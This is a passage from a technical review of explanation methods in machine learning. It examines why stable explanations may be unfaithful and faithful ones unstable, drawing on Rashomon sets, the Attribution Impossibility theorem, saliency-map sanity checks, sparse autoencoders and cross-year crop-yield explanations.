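SmoothGrad smooths the explanation. If the random noise $a$ that it adds to each copy of the input follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ for each feature, then with enough copies the average gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla f(x+a)\bigr] = \nabla\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x+a)\bigr].$$

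The right-hand side is the gradient of a function whose value at $x$ is the model's average output around $x$. SmoothGrad is faithful to that averaged function, but the lender makes decisions with the original model.

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, prove that a simplified version of LIME gives the same explanation as SmoothGrad when both use many copies. They also give a bound on how fast either explanation can change. If the model's gradient never exceeds $G$ in size, the explanation changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two inputs, where

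$$L = \frac{G}{2\sigma}.$$

The proof compares the noisy copies of two nearby inputs. More noise makes the two sets overlap more, so their average gradients are more alike. For a maximum gradient of 4, raising $\sigma$ from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers $L$ from 20 to 4.

The constant in this bound appears to be too small. Take the V-shaped function $f(x)=4|x|$, whose gradient is −4 to the left of zero and +4 to the right. SmoothGrad gives

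$$4\bigl(2\Phi(x/\sigma)-1\bigr),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At zero, this changes at a rate of about $3.2/\sigma$, which is 32 for $\sigma=0.1$ and 6.4 for $\sigma=0.5$. Both figures exceed the stated limits, but the effect of the noise is as Agarwal and colleagues describe: five times as much noise makes the explanation change a fifth as fast.

For the same function, more smoothing makes the explanation more stable but less accurate at $x=0.1$. The model's output there rises at a rate of 4 per unit of $x$. SmoothGrad gives a rate of 2.7 with $\sigma=0.1$ and only 0.6 with $\sigma=0.5$, because many of the noisy copies of the input fall on the other side of the corner, where the output slopes the other way.

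The bound does not apply to the job tenure tree, because a tree's output has no gradient at a threshold. Within each branch the output is flat, so the gradient is zero, and SmoothGrad gives every feature a score of zero for every applicant. These scores are perfectly stable but do not explain the decision. The simplified LIME uses the model's outputs instead of its gradients, so it can still detect the threshold. For applicants at 2.99 and 3.01, about half of the copies would go down each branch, and the explanation would mix savings with payment history although each decision depended on only one of them.

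Smoothing the model avoids this mismatch, because the explanation then describes the model that makes the decisions. Sengupta and colleagues suggest this as one remedy for a model with jumps. But some jumps should stay, such as when the law sets a minimum age for a loan and a lender's model has to treat applicants just below that age differently from those just above it.

### What an erratic explanation reveals about the model

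A defender of input stability could accept all of this and still object that if a correct explanation is erratic, the model must be erratic too, which is a reason not to trust it. An applicant would reasonably be suspicious of a lender whose reasons changed completely because she applied a week later.

Zhou and colleagues make the milder argument that slowly changing explanations are easier to understand, whether or not they are correct, because readers can find patterns in them. One of their experiments shows how badly a reader can go wrong without such patterns. They used SHAP to explain a language model that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. In one sentence, the word "memorable" had a score of 0.48. A reader might expect more strongly positive words to score at least as high, but only 3.1 percent of them did. Covering 90 percent of these words' scores required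 a range from −0.01 to 1, which includes almost every possible positive score.

These words came from different sentences, so the experiment doesn't test tiny changes in the input, but it does show that a correct explanation of one case may be a poor guide to others. Making explanations easier to understand, however, can make them less accurate. Zhou and colleagues note that a full record of a model's calculations would be the most correct explanation and probably the least understandable, and that scoring every feature zero would be easy to understand but completely wrong.

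The defender's reply is sound, but it gives a reason to distrust the model rather than the explanation. If the tree switches from savings to payment history at three years, an explanation that shows the switch gives the lender a chance to find and fix it. Rejecting the explanation as unstable, or smoothing it until it no longer shows the switch, would take away that chance.

The reply also depends on knowing that the explanation is faithful to the model. A poor explanation method can produce erratic results for a smooth model, so instability alone doesn't show whether the method or the model caused it. Using an unstable explanation as evidence against a model therefore requires a separate check that the explanation describes the model correctly.

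Even when the model causes the jump, the jump may be justified. A legal age limit is a good reason for a sudden change, whereas a cut-off at exactly three years in a job may be an accident of the training data. Errors in the records make an accidental cut-off worse. If errors in recorded job tenure follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 years, an applicant with 2.99 years will be recorded as having more than three about 46 percent of the time, while this almost never happens to an applicant with 2.5 years. The explanation may describe perfectly how the tree treats the recorded figure, but the reasons given to the applicant near the cut-off could still be the result of a clerical error.

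### Judging an explanation against its model

Explanations should still be stable across reruns, because rerunning SHAP on the same model and the same applicant changes neither the input nor the model's output. The standard for input stability, however, must take the model into account. For SHAP, the bound from Khan and colleagues provides such a standard. Suppose again that a model has nine features and $L=0.5$, and that the explanations of two applicants who are 0.02 apart differ by 1. The exact SHAP values could differ by at most 0.06, so nearly all of the difference must come from estimation error. For the job tenure tree, the same difference of 1 may be correct, but a single limit on the local Lipschitz ratio for all models would treat the two cases alike.

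The relevant kind of smoothness also depends on the explanation method. The output of the V-shaped function never jumps, so its SHAP values must change gradually. But its gradient jumps from −4 to 4, so a correct saliency map must jump too. An analyst judging a saliency map should therefore check how fast the model's gradient changes, not just how fast its output changes.

People who receive an explanation usually can't examine the model themselves. Günther and colleagues propose that the provider attach an explanation card, which describes the cases to which the explanation applies. In their example, a decision tree trained on German credit records rejects a loan applicant who has no savings. The card's advice is to open a savings account and put 100 Deutschmarks in it. According to the card, this advice remains valid if she saves more, as long as she doesn't open a checking account, but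 a change in her job or number of dependants could alter the decision.

The card also states that similar applicants get the same reason and advice if they are younger than 26.5, have no checking account and have less than 100 marks in savings. An applicant who is about to pass that age can see that the explanation may soon stop applying to her. If the range were too narrow for the advice to be useful, the card would show that too.

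## Correlated features and equally accurate models

Hancox-Li observes that models that work differently can be expected to have different explanations, so a correct explanation may have to change after retraining. How often that happens depends on how much equally accurate models differ in how they work.

### Race and criminal history in the Rashomon set

Dong and Rudin (2019), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, measured these differences using records of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Their models predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years from six yes-or-no features, including whether the defendant was black, was under 20 and had a prior criminal record. They examined the Rashomon set, which they define as every model $f$ of a given type whose prediction error $L(f)$ is close to that of the best model $f^*$:

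$$L(f) \le (1+\epsilon)\,L(f^*).$$

With $\epsilon = 0.05$, for example, the set contains every model whose error is at most 5 percent above the minimum.

To measure how much a model relies on a feature, they used a form of permutation importance, dividing the model's error after shuffling the feature by its error before. A result of 1 means the model doesn't rely on the feature, and 1.05 means shuffling raises the error by 5 percent.

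Among the logistic regression models in the set, reliance on criminal history reached 1.13 and reliance on race reached about 1.05. Reliance on criminal history was only between 1.025 and 1.075 in the models that relied most on race, and the models that relied most on criminal history relied less on race. Some models did not use race at all, and a few did not use criminal history. Decision trees showed the same trade-off, but it did not hold for every pair of features, since models could rely less on criminal history without relying more on age.

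Faithful explanations of two equally accurate models could therefore differ on whether race matters. Dong and Rudin use this to criticise the news organisation ProPublica, which had fitted a model to the scores of COMPAS, a risk assessment tool that American courts use. ProPublica's model depended on race, and its journalists concluded that COMPAS did too. Dong and Rudin argue that another model might fit the scores equally well without race. Their argument is logically sound, but their own models predict reoffending rather than COMPAS scores, so Dong and Rudin don't show that such a model exists.

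### How correlation makes a swap cheap

Models can trade one feature for another when the two carry much of the same information. Suppose that a borrower's true risk score is $0.35x_1 + 0.25x_2$ plus random noise with variance 1. Each feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between them is $\rho$. A model that reverses the two weights makes predictions that differ from the best ones by $0.1(x_2 - x_1)$, so its mean squared error is higher by

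$$0.1^2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(x_2-x_1)^2\bigr] = 0.02\,(1-\rho).$$

If the features are uncorrelated, the reversal adds 0.02 to a minimum error of 1, or 2 percent. If their correlation is 0.85, it adds only 0.3 percent. A lender who accepts any model with an error within 1 percent of the minimum would accept the reversed model only in the second case. Small chance differences in training could then determine which feature the lender's model relies on most.

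Two features must be similar in importance, as well as highly correlated, for a model that reverses their weights to be about equally accurate. If the true weights were 0.55 and 0.05, reversing them would raise the error by 7.5 percent even with a correlation of 0.85.

### Why no single ranking fits every model

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that if good models put two features in opposite orders, no ranking can have all three of the following properties:

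- It is faithful, meaning that it never puts two features in the opposite order from a model's own importance scores.
- It is stable, meaning that it is the same for every model.
- It is complete, meaning that it puts one feature of every pair above the other, with no ties.

Their main example is a credit model that uses income and the debt-to-income ratio, which compares a borrower's debts with her income. The two have a correlation of about 0.85, ignoring its sign. Suppose that model A gives income an importance of 0.12 and the ratio 0.09, while model B, which is about as accurate, gives income 0.09 and the ratio 0.12. The proof then takes four steps:

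1. A complete ranking must put either income or the ratio higher.
2. If it puts income higher, stability requires the same order for model B. But B relies more on the ratio, so the ranking is unfaithful to B.
3. If it puts the ratio higher, stability requires the same order for model A. But A relies more on income, so the ranking is unfaithful to A.
4. Both options fail, so no ranking is faithful to both models, the same for both, and complete.

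Caraker and colleagues define faithfulness more strictly, requiring the ranking to reproduce every difference in a model's scores. Models A and B then require opposite orders, so the contradiction follows even without completeness. Giving up completeness would not help, because a tie would be unfaithful to both models. Under the weaker definition above, a tie avoids the contradiction, and the remedy Caraker and colleagues propose depends on that definition.

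The theorem implies that a faithful explanation need not stay the same after retraining. If the rankings for models A and B are both complete and faithful, they must differ. An auditor who rejected both because they differ would be rejecting two correct descriptions.

A single conflicting model among thousands is enough to satisfy the theorem's assumption, so the theorem does not show how often such conflicts occur. If a share $p$ of models puts income first, two randomly chosen models differ on whether income comes first with probability $2p(1-p)$. This probability is 50 percent when the models are evenly split and 18 percent when nine in ten put income first.

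### How often the credit example happens

Caraker and colleagues describe the ranking of income and the debt-to-income ratio as a coin flip. Depending on the random seed, the lender would cite either insufficient income or excessive debt relative to income as the main reason for a refusal.

The problem was milder in their own data. They generated 10,000 artificial credit records with a correlation of 0.99 between the two features, then trained 25 XGBoost models. The order of the two features flipped only 8 percent of the time. Income and credit score never changed places, despite a correlation of 0.98, because one was clearly more important than the other. On 32,581 real loans from the lending platform Lending Club, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable.

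Disagreement was much greater in a further simulation, in which Caraker and colleagues gave 25 models five overlapping measures of income, including salary and bonus, with correlations of 0.7. Of 6,602 refused applicants, 43 percent had a top reason that depended on the model. A lender can therefore create much of the instability by splitting one underlying quantity into several features. Reporting a single score for "income" would stop salary and bonus from swapping places as the top reason, without changing the model.

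### Averaging over many models

Caraker and colleagues propose a remedy, DASH, that gives up completeness. The lender trains $M$ models with different seeds, calculates each feature's average absolute SHAP value in each model, and averages these importances across the models. If two features are equally important on average, the lender reports a tie.

The number of models required depends on how close the two features are. Let $\Delta$ be the long-run average gap between their importances, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the gap from one model to the next. The average gap over $M$ independent models has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{M}$. If it follows a bell curve, the chance that it has the wrong sign is

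$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta\sqrt{M}}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. To keep this chance at or below 5 percent, $\Delta\sqrt{M}/\sigma$ must be at least 1.645. Squaring both sides gives

$$M \ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

Suppose that income is more important than the debt-to-income ratio by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Then $\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ is 25, and the lender needs $2.71 \times 25 = 67.75$, or 68 models. Averaging over 68 models reduces the chance of ranking the ratio first from 42 percent, the figure for a single model, to 5 percent. Two lenders who each averaged 68 models would still disagree about this pair 9.5 percent of the time. Cutting the error rate to 1 percent would take 136 models. Halving the gap to 0.01 while keeping the error rate at 5 percent would take 271. If the gap is exactly zero, the features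 are tied, and averaging more models cannot establish an order.

Two averages are almost never exactly equal, so the lender needs a rule for declaring a tie. Caraker and colleagues divide the observed gap by its estimated standard error, $\hat\sigma/\sqrt{M}$, and treat the order as unreliable if the ratio is below 1.96. This rule is stricter than the formula for the number of models. With 68 models in the example, the expected ratio is 1.65, so the lender would declare a tie about 62 percent of the time even though income is more important on average.

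They also suggest estimating $\sigma$ and $\Delta$ from a pilot of five models, which is too few for close pairs. In the example, the pilot's estimate of the gap would have a standard deviation of about 0.045, more than twice the true gap of 0.02. A pilot could easily show a gap of 0.06, and the formula would then give 8 models instead of 68.

Averaging makes rankings more consistent. In simulations, averaging over 25 models reduced flips between correlated features from 16–19 percent to 3–4 percent. One of Caraker and colleagues' results on real data is less convincing. In a breast cancer dataset, the order of two measurements of cell nuclei, perimeter and area, still flipped 30 percent of the time with 25 models but never with 50. They had trained only 50 models, so if they drew each group without repeats, every group of 50 was the same and the order could not flip. By their formula, this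 pair needs about 120 models, and an average over 50 would get the order wrong about 14 percent of the time.

### How strong the evidence is

*The Attribution Impossibility* is a preprint by three independent researchers. Readers can check the main theorem themselves because its proof is a few lines long, but the experiments deserve more caution.

The best-known figure comes from a survey of 77 public datasets by Caraker and colleagues, which classed 52 of them (68 percent) as unstable. They trained 20 XGBoost models on each dataset and examined every pair of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5. They called a dataset unstable if, for any such pair, more than 10 percent of the models disagreed with the majority about which feature ranked higher.

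The survey counted a dataset as unstable if a single pair of features failed, however little those features mattered. According to the paper's introduction, the most important feature changes in 68 percent of the datasets, but the survey did not test this. Datasets with more features also have more pairs that can fail. Of the datasets with fewer than 20 features, 35 percent were unstable, compared with 93 percent of the rest.

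Caraker and colleagues call 68 percent a conservative lower bound because 20 models may be too few to detect some unstable pairs. But small samples can also make stable pairs look unstable. If 5 percent of all possible models would reverse a pair, there is a 7.5 percent chance that at least 3 of 20 will. With 30 such independent pairs, the chance that at least one crosses the instability threshold is about 90 percent. The true share of unstable datasets could therefore be higher or lower than 68 percent.

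The measured instability also depends on how the models are compared. On the breast cancer data, which have 30 features and so 435 feature pairs, Caraker and colleagues first trained 50 models on different random splits and calculated SHAP values on each model's own test records. The order of the two features was unstable for 37 percent of pairs. When every model used the same training and test records and only the seed changed, the figure fell to 23 percent. They attribute the difference to the changing test records, but the training records had also changed between models in the first comparison, so either could be responsible. The survey used a fixed set of records to calculate SHAP values for each dataset, so changing test records cannot explain its result.

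An experiment with neural networks gives better evidence that the models themselves differ. Across 20 networks trained on the breast cancer data, 87 percent of pairs were unstable. When the researchers kept one network fixed and reran SHAP 20 times with new background records, only 11 percent of pairs were unstable. Most of the instability therefore came from differences between the networks.

XGBoost can train each tree on a random part of the records and features. When Caraker and colleagues turned this off in the same paper, all 50 models gave identical rankings across seeds. Random sampling is off by default, so the short program they print for DASH, which changes only the seed, would train 25 identical models unless the user turned sampling on. The resulting ranking would look perfectly stable but give no information about the other good models.

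### What the computer-checked proof certifies

Caraker and colleagues checked their mathematics with Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. They report 305 verified theorems and lemmas, and say the process exposed two logical inconsistencies they had missed. The main theorem assumes only that some models rank the two features in opposite orders.

The Lean check certifies that the conclusion follows from the assumption and the definitions, but not that a particular lender's models satisfy the assumption, which is a question about data. The formal assumption also doesn't mention accuracy, so a useless model could supply the conflicting order. The researcher has to restrict the theorem to accurate models and show that some of them do produce conflicting orders. The theorem also includes completeness as a condition, although its strict definition of faithfulness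 makes that condition unnecessary, and the Lean check did not prevent this.

Other results rest on additional assumptions, including six about how trained models use their features. One such result is that when two features have correlation $\rho$, XGBoost gives the feature it happens to use first $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the importance of the other. At a correlation of 0.9, the ratio should be 5.3, but in simulations it was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. The prediction can be wrong even if the proof is valid, because the assumptions describe an idealised form of training. Caraker and colleagues accept that these formulas are only order-of-magnitude predictions.

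### Reporting what all good models agree on

Earlier researchers had proposed explanations that cover a whole set of models. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) introduced "model class reliance", the range from the least to the most that any well-performing model relies on a feature. For race in the Florida data, this range would run from 1 to about 1.05 for Dong and Rudin's logistic models. A court could see from it that a good model can use race but doesn't have to.

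Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, apply a similar idea to rankings. They rank one feature above another only if it ranks higher in every model in the Rashomon set, and otherwise leave the two unranked. The result is a partial order, in which income and savings may both rank above age without being ranked against each other.

They use a simulation to show why averaging explanations across models can mislead. The true formula treats two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, identically. They trained five neural networks and explained each network's prediction for a case where the two features had equal values. Four networks ranked $x_2$ above $x_1$, and so did the average scores, which were 4.65 for $x_2$ and 3.90 for $x_1$. The fifth network, the second most accurate, ranked $x_1$ higher. A partial order leaves $x_1$ and $x_2$ unranked relative to each other, which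 fits the true formula, but places both above the other two features because all five networks agree on that.

Every order that passes this test also appears in the average, since a gap that is positive in every model has a positive average. But the average can also rank pairs that fail the test. In the example with an average gap of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.10, averaging over enough models will put income first, although 42 percent of the individual models put the debt-to-income ratio first. Laberge and colleagues would never rank this pair, because their partial order includes only rankings that hold whichever good model the lender chooses. The average shows which feature matters more across the models that training tends to produce.

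Requiring unanimity lets one unusual model rule out a ranking that thousands of others share. The result also depends on the tolerance $\epsilon$, since a looser tolerance admits more models and leaves fewer rankings that they all share. Finding the whole Rashomon set is also hard. Laberge and colleagues' method covers linear and additive models, kernel ridge regression and random forests, but not neural networks. Retraining with new seeds is easier, but it finds only the models that the training algorithm tends to produce and can miss others that are just as accurate.

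### An average does not explain the model that decided

DASH leaves the lender's model unchanged, which Caraker and colleagues present as an advantage. But the lender then decides with one model and explains the decision with many others. Suppose that half of all good models use only income and the other half use only the debt-to-income ratio. The lasso can produce such models because it tends to keep one of two highly correlated features and drop the other. If the feature that a model uses always has an importance of 0.40, each feature's average importance is 0.20. This average becomes perfectly stable as the number of models grows, but neither feature has an importance of 0.20 in any of the models.

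The mismatch could harm a refused applicant. When the two features tie, Caraker and colleagues would have the lender tell her that income and the debt-to-income ratio are "jointly the primary risk factors". She might then pay off a loan, which lowers her ratio but leaves her income unchanged. If the lender's model uses only income, this will not change its assessment of her. It would be accurate to say only that good models disagree about the order of the two features, but the suggested wording is a claim about her own refusal.

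Caraker and colleagues partly accept the point. For debugging a model already in use, they recommend showing its own SHAP values with a warning about instability. They are less careful about fairness audits, arguing that an audit of whether a model relies on a stand-in for race, such as zip code, depends on the random seed and not on the model's actual reliance. But if one seed produces a model that relies on zip code and another produces a model that doesn't, the audits should disagree. An auditor can avoid the problem by examining the model the lender uses. The average would be unsuitable because it could make a model that relies heavily on zip code look harmless.

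*Shapley variable importance clouds for interpretable machine learning* (2021) shows how this could happen with the Florida data. It averages each feature's importance over 350 nearly optimal logistic regression models. Prior and juvenile criminal history were the most important features, and the average importance of race was not clearly above zero. The averages alone don't show that some equally good models rely on race. The paper warns that averages alone can make a feature's importance look fixed.

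One way to remove the mismatch is to make decisions with the average of the models. SHAP values are weighted sums of a model's outputs, so they average in the same way as the outputs do. For $M$ models $f_1,\dots,f_M$ and their average $\bar f$,

$$\phi_i(\bar f, x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\phi_i(f_m, x),$$

provided that every calculation uses the same background data. This also answers Matijevic and Yau's objection that an average of networks has no single explanation, at least for SHAP. The averaged SHAP values are then faithful to the model that decides, and they vary less after retraining because both the predictions and the explanations are averages. DASH scores do not have this property, because DASH drops the signs before averaging. If a feature has a SHAP value of +0.2 in one model and −0.2 in another, it contributes nothing to their average prediction, but its average absolute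 value is 0.2.

A lender can also keep a single model and state why it chose that one, though the model's explanation would still differ from those of other good models. Dong and Rudin recommend looking within the Rashomon set for a model that does not use race, or one that relies less on data of doubtful quality. They tried this with survey data on whether people would accept a coffee shop coupon while driving. One question, about whether the driver had an urgent destination, was hard to answer realistically in a survey. The model in the set that relied least on that question had a prediction error about 3 percent higher than the best model's.

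## Why a stable explanation can still be wrong

A method that gave each of two features a score of 0.5, whatever the model and the case, would pass every stability test because its output would never change. If the correct scores were 0.9 and 0.1, it would be wrong by 0.4 on each feature every time. In the bias-variance formula, all of this error is bias, which comparing runs cannot reveal.

Caraker and colleagues propose a remedy that allows ties, but the definition of faithfulness behind it would also accept the constant method. Nobody would recommend explaining loan decisions this way, but methods in use can have the same fault to a lesser degree. Their explanations may not depend on the model, or they may repeat the same error, reflect the shape of the data, or describe a pattern that doesn't last.

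### Maps that hardly depend on the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether explanations of image classifiers depend on what the classifier has learned. They computed saliency maps for a trained network, then recomputed them as they replaced its weights with random numbers. They started at the output and worked down, through 17 blocks of layers in the largest network, until nothing the network had learned was left. A map that explains what the network learned should change a great deal during this process.

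Plain gradient maps changed, but Guided Backprop, a variant that discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network, gave almost the same maps throughout. In another test, the researchers shuffled the training images' labels, so the network could memorise them but only guess on new images. Guided Backprop still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit's strokes.

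These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no model. An edge detector would have perfect rerun and retraining stability, because neither test changes the picture.

Some methods multiply each pixel's gradient by its brightness, and Adebayo and colleagues found that the resulting maps still showed the outline of a bird after they randomised several blocks of the network. To see why, suppose three pixels have brightness 0, 0.9 and 0.8. With gradients of 2, −1 and 1, the scores are 0, −0.9 and 0.8. With unrelated gradients of −3, 1 and −2, they are 0, 0.9 and −1.6. The two nonzero scores have changed sign, but if the display ignores signs, both maps show one dark pixel and two bright ones. In the experiment, the rank correlation between the original and randomised maps stayed high when the researchers ignored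 signs, but fell to zero almost immediately when they included them.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, dispute how much a failed test proves. They point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A random network may respond to the digit too, so the correct maps for the trained and random networks could be nearly the same. They designed tasks in which the correct maps must differ. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digit pictures, then trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. Guided Backprop highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second, and both maps differed from the random network's. Their evidence is mainly a set of example maps, but it refutes the claim that Guided Backprop's maps never depend on the model.

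Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two more problems. One is that noisy maps do well. A common measure of similarity between two maps, $A$ and $B$, includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances within a patch of each map, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. For identical maps the factor is 1. For two maps of unrelated noise the covariance is zero, so with variances of 1 and $C=0.01$ the factor is only 0.005. Pure noise therefore appears to be extremely sensitive to the model, although it contains no information about it.

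The other problem is that a correct map should sometimes stay partly the same when layers are randomized. If the lower layers of a network don't respond to the surface of a lake, no change to the upper layers can make the lake affect the output, so a faithful map will leave it blank both before and after the change. Some networks also have connections that carry signals around a layer, so the output may change little when that layer is randomized. Binder and colleagues also report that Guided Backprop did better than plain gradients in a direct test of faithfulness.

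*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two fixes. One averages over several samples to reduce the effect of noise, and the other avoids measuring the similarity between maps.

None of these critics defends an explanation that is independent of the model. Their results mean that an unchanged map is a reason to investigate, and that a change doesn't show the method is faithful. Even so, Adebayo and colleagues' finding undermines stability as evidence. On ordinary photographs, a user of Guided Backprop would have seen nearly the same map from a network that had learned nothing, so the user can learn little about retrained networks from the map's consistency across them.

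Latents from a GPT-2 with random weights suggested that the same difficulty arises with language models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. Another language model described what each latent responded to, and the researchers scored how well the descriptions predicted where the latents were active. In the larger models, the trained and random versions often had similar scores, and both scored well above a control that gave each word a new random code every time it appeared.

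Latents in random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while those in trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues also suggest that a random network may preserve patterns already present in the text, in which case an autoencoder could describe those patterns correctly. This resembles Yona and Greenfeld's objection about digits.

A medical AI system can become less accurate while its saliency maps stay the same. Zhang, Chao and colleagues, in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, altered chest X-rays so subtly that experts who tried to identify the altered images were right less than 44.8 percent of the time. With a commercial prototype, the alterations cut a standard measure of diagnostic accuracy by 8.6 percent without affecting the saliency map. The map would score perfectly on the usual measure of input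 stability, because nearly identical images received the same explanation. But a radiologist relying on it would have had no sign that the system had become less accurate.

In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021) tested saliency maps on two large public radiology datasets and concluded that their use in medical imaging needs extra scrutiny. They recommend using a model trained to locate or outline abnormalities when a hospital wants to know where one is.

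### Errors that repeat in every run

An explanation method can respond to the model and still make the same mistake each time. In lending, for example, the K-Means shortcut for SHAP made explanations more consistent but could change most of the top-three lists.

Sparse autoencoders appear to have this kind of bias towards whatever is common. Nobody knows the correct list of directions in a language model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained four autoencoder designs and set each one to the correct number of latents and the correct average number of active latents.

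Some directions were active in about 6 percent of samples and others in only one in 300,000, to imitate the uneven frequencies that researchers find in practice. All four designs captured about 71 percent of the variance in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. Almost all the directions they recovered were among the most frequent.

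The training objective explains why an autoencoder can miss rare directions. Missing one causes errors in almost no samples, whereas missing a common direction causes errors in many. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, the most common direction was active about 20,000 times as often as the rarest. They didn't test whether repeated runs miss the same directions, but every run minimises the same error, so there is little reason to expect a new random seed to recover the rare ones. Agreement between runs could then make an incomplete list of directions look complete.

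Even when all the directions were equally common, three of the four designs recovered almost none of them, so frequency wasn't the only cause. One design found only 3 of the 3,200, while TopK recovered 99.9 percent. The three designs still captured about 67 percent of the variance, so an autoencoder can evidently rebuild activations fairly well from the wrong directions.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on real language models, with some parts fixed at random values or held close to them. These scored nearly as well as fully trained autoencoders, with 0.87 against 0.90 for how interpretable the latents were and 0.69 against 0.72 for how well individual latents picked out known concepts. One version kept the decoder's directions fixed at their random starting values. If a developer reused the same random directions in every run, the directions would match perfectly between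 runs, although no run had learned them from the model.

### Groups that come from the shape of the data

Stable clustering results don't show that the groups are real. In 2006, Shai Ben-David, Ulrike von Luxburg and Dávid Pál studied algorithms that choose the grouping that minimizes a measure of error, such as the average squared distance from each record to the centre of its group in k-means. They proved that if only one grouping minimizes this error for the whole population, the results become perfectly stable as the sample grows. If several groupings tie because the data are symmetric, the results stay unstable however many records there are.

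Suppose the records are points scattered evenly over a rectangle with height 1 and width $a$. They contain no clusters, but an analyst asks k-means for two. A vertical cut through the middle puts each group's centre $a/4$ from the middle of the rectangle, which lowers the average squared distance between a point and its group's centre by $a^2/16$. A horizontal cut lowers it by $1/16$.

If the rectangle is a square, the two cuts tie, and random variation in the sample determines which one k-means makes. About half of all pairs of samples will produce the same cut. The other pairs will produce groupings that match no better than chance, so the average adjusted Rand index will be about 0.5. If the width is instead 1.1, the vertical cut lowers the k-means objective by 0.076 and the horizontal one by 0.063. With enough records, k-means will make the vertical cut every time and the index will approach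 1, even though the groups are no more real than they were in the square.

The wrong number of groups can be stable for the same reason. Imagine three equally large, tight clumps of records at positions 0, 1 and 3 on a line. If k-means is set to find two groups, it will always merge the clumps at 0 and 1. If the third clump were at 2 instead, merging either neighbouring pair would give the same error, and the result would vary between samples. Two groups is the wrong answer in both cases, and only the spacing of the clumps determines whether it is stable. Analysts often choose the number of groups that gives the most stable result, which can therefore lead them to the wrong number.

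The theorem applies to very large samples and an algorithm that always finds the optimal grouping. Real k-means can stop at a worse grouping that depends on where it started, which is another source of instability. But the theorem explains how a result like the one on the TCGA breast cancer records is possible, where fairly stable groups matched none of the known classes. It also shows that collecting more records doesn't solve this problem, because a larger sample makes a meaningless grouping more repeatable.

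### Explanations that fail the next year

An explanation may also be right about the data it came from but wrong about the cases people want to apply it to. In *Measurable Does Not Imply Transportable*, Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi (2026) tested whether an explanation of past maize harvests would hold for the next one. They used several years of trials across North America, with 107,399 observations from about 270 environments, each being one location in one year.

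The study described each environment with 16 measures of heat, water, dryness, soil and crop canopy. An explanation gave each measure a number, whose sign showed whether that measure went with higher or lower values of the target. The sign came from a regression, and SHAP values from an XGBoost model helped set the size. The explanation therefore describes a relation in the data, and the study doesn't test whether it is faithful to a particular model.

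The researchers explained both the average yield in an environment and how yield changed along the main line of genetic variation among the maize hybrids, measured as a slope within each environment. The slope shows which growing conditions favour which hybrids, so it is closer to what a breeder needs to know.

For each year from 2019 to 2023, an explanation built from the previous five years was compared with one built from that year's trials, using cosine similarity, which is at most 1. The explanations of average yield carried over well, with a median similarity of 0.83 and a minimum of 0.74. For the genetic slope, the median was only 0.30, and similarities ranged from 0.01 to 0.82.

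The slope explanations had looked reliable in an ordinary stability test. They hardly changed when Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi resampled the data from a single context and rebuilt them.

| Year | Similarity between resamples from the same context | Similarity between the past explanation and that year's |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.87–0.95 | 0.01 |
| 2021 | 0.86–0.91 | 0.36 |
| 2022 | 0.87–0.91 | 0.30 |
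| 2023 | 0.77–0.81 | 0.18 |

In 2019, by contrast, the slope explanation carried over better than the one for average yield. Noisy measurement doesn't account for the difference between years. The researchers estimated each slope separately from two halves of the hybrids, and the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.35 in 2019, when the explanation carried over, and 0.80 in 2020, when it failed completely.

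The researchers fixed their definitions before analysing the 2024 harvest and predicted a similarity of 0.83 for average yield (range 0.76 to 0.94). The actual similarity was 0.81. For the slope, which had varied too much for them to make a prediction, the similarity was 0.27. In a later check, three of the five most important measures in the past explanation of average yield were still in the top five in 2024, but none of the five for the slope were.

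Dividing data at random can hide how much an explanation changes when conditions change. When Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi divided the environments at random instead of by year, the median similarity for the slope rose from 0.30 to 0.51. Gan and colleagues also used random splits, and a lender who resamples last year's records is running the same type of test. Neither test can show whether an explanation will stay the same under new conditions.

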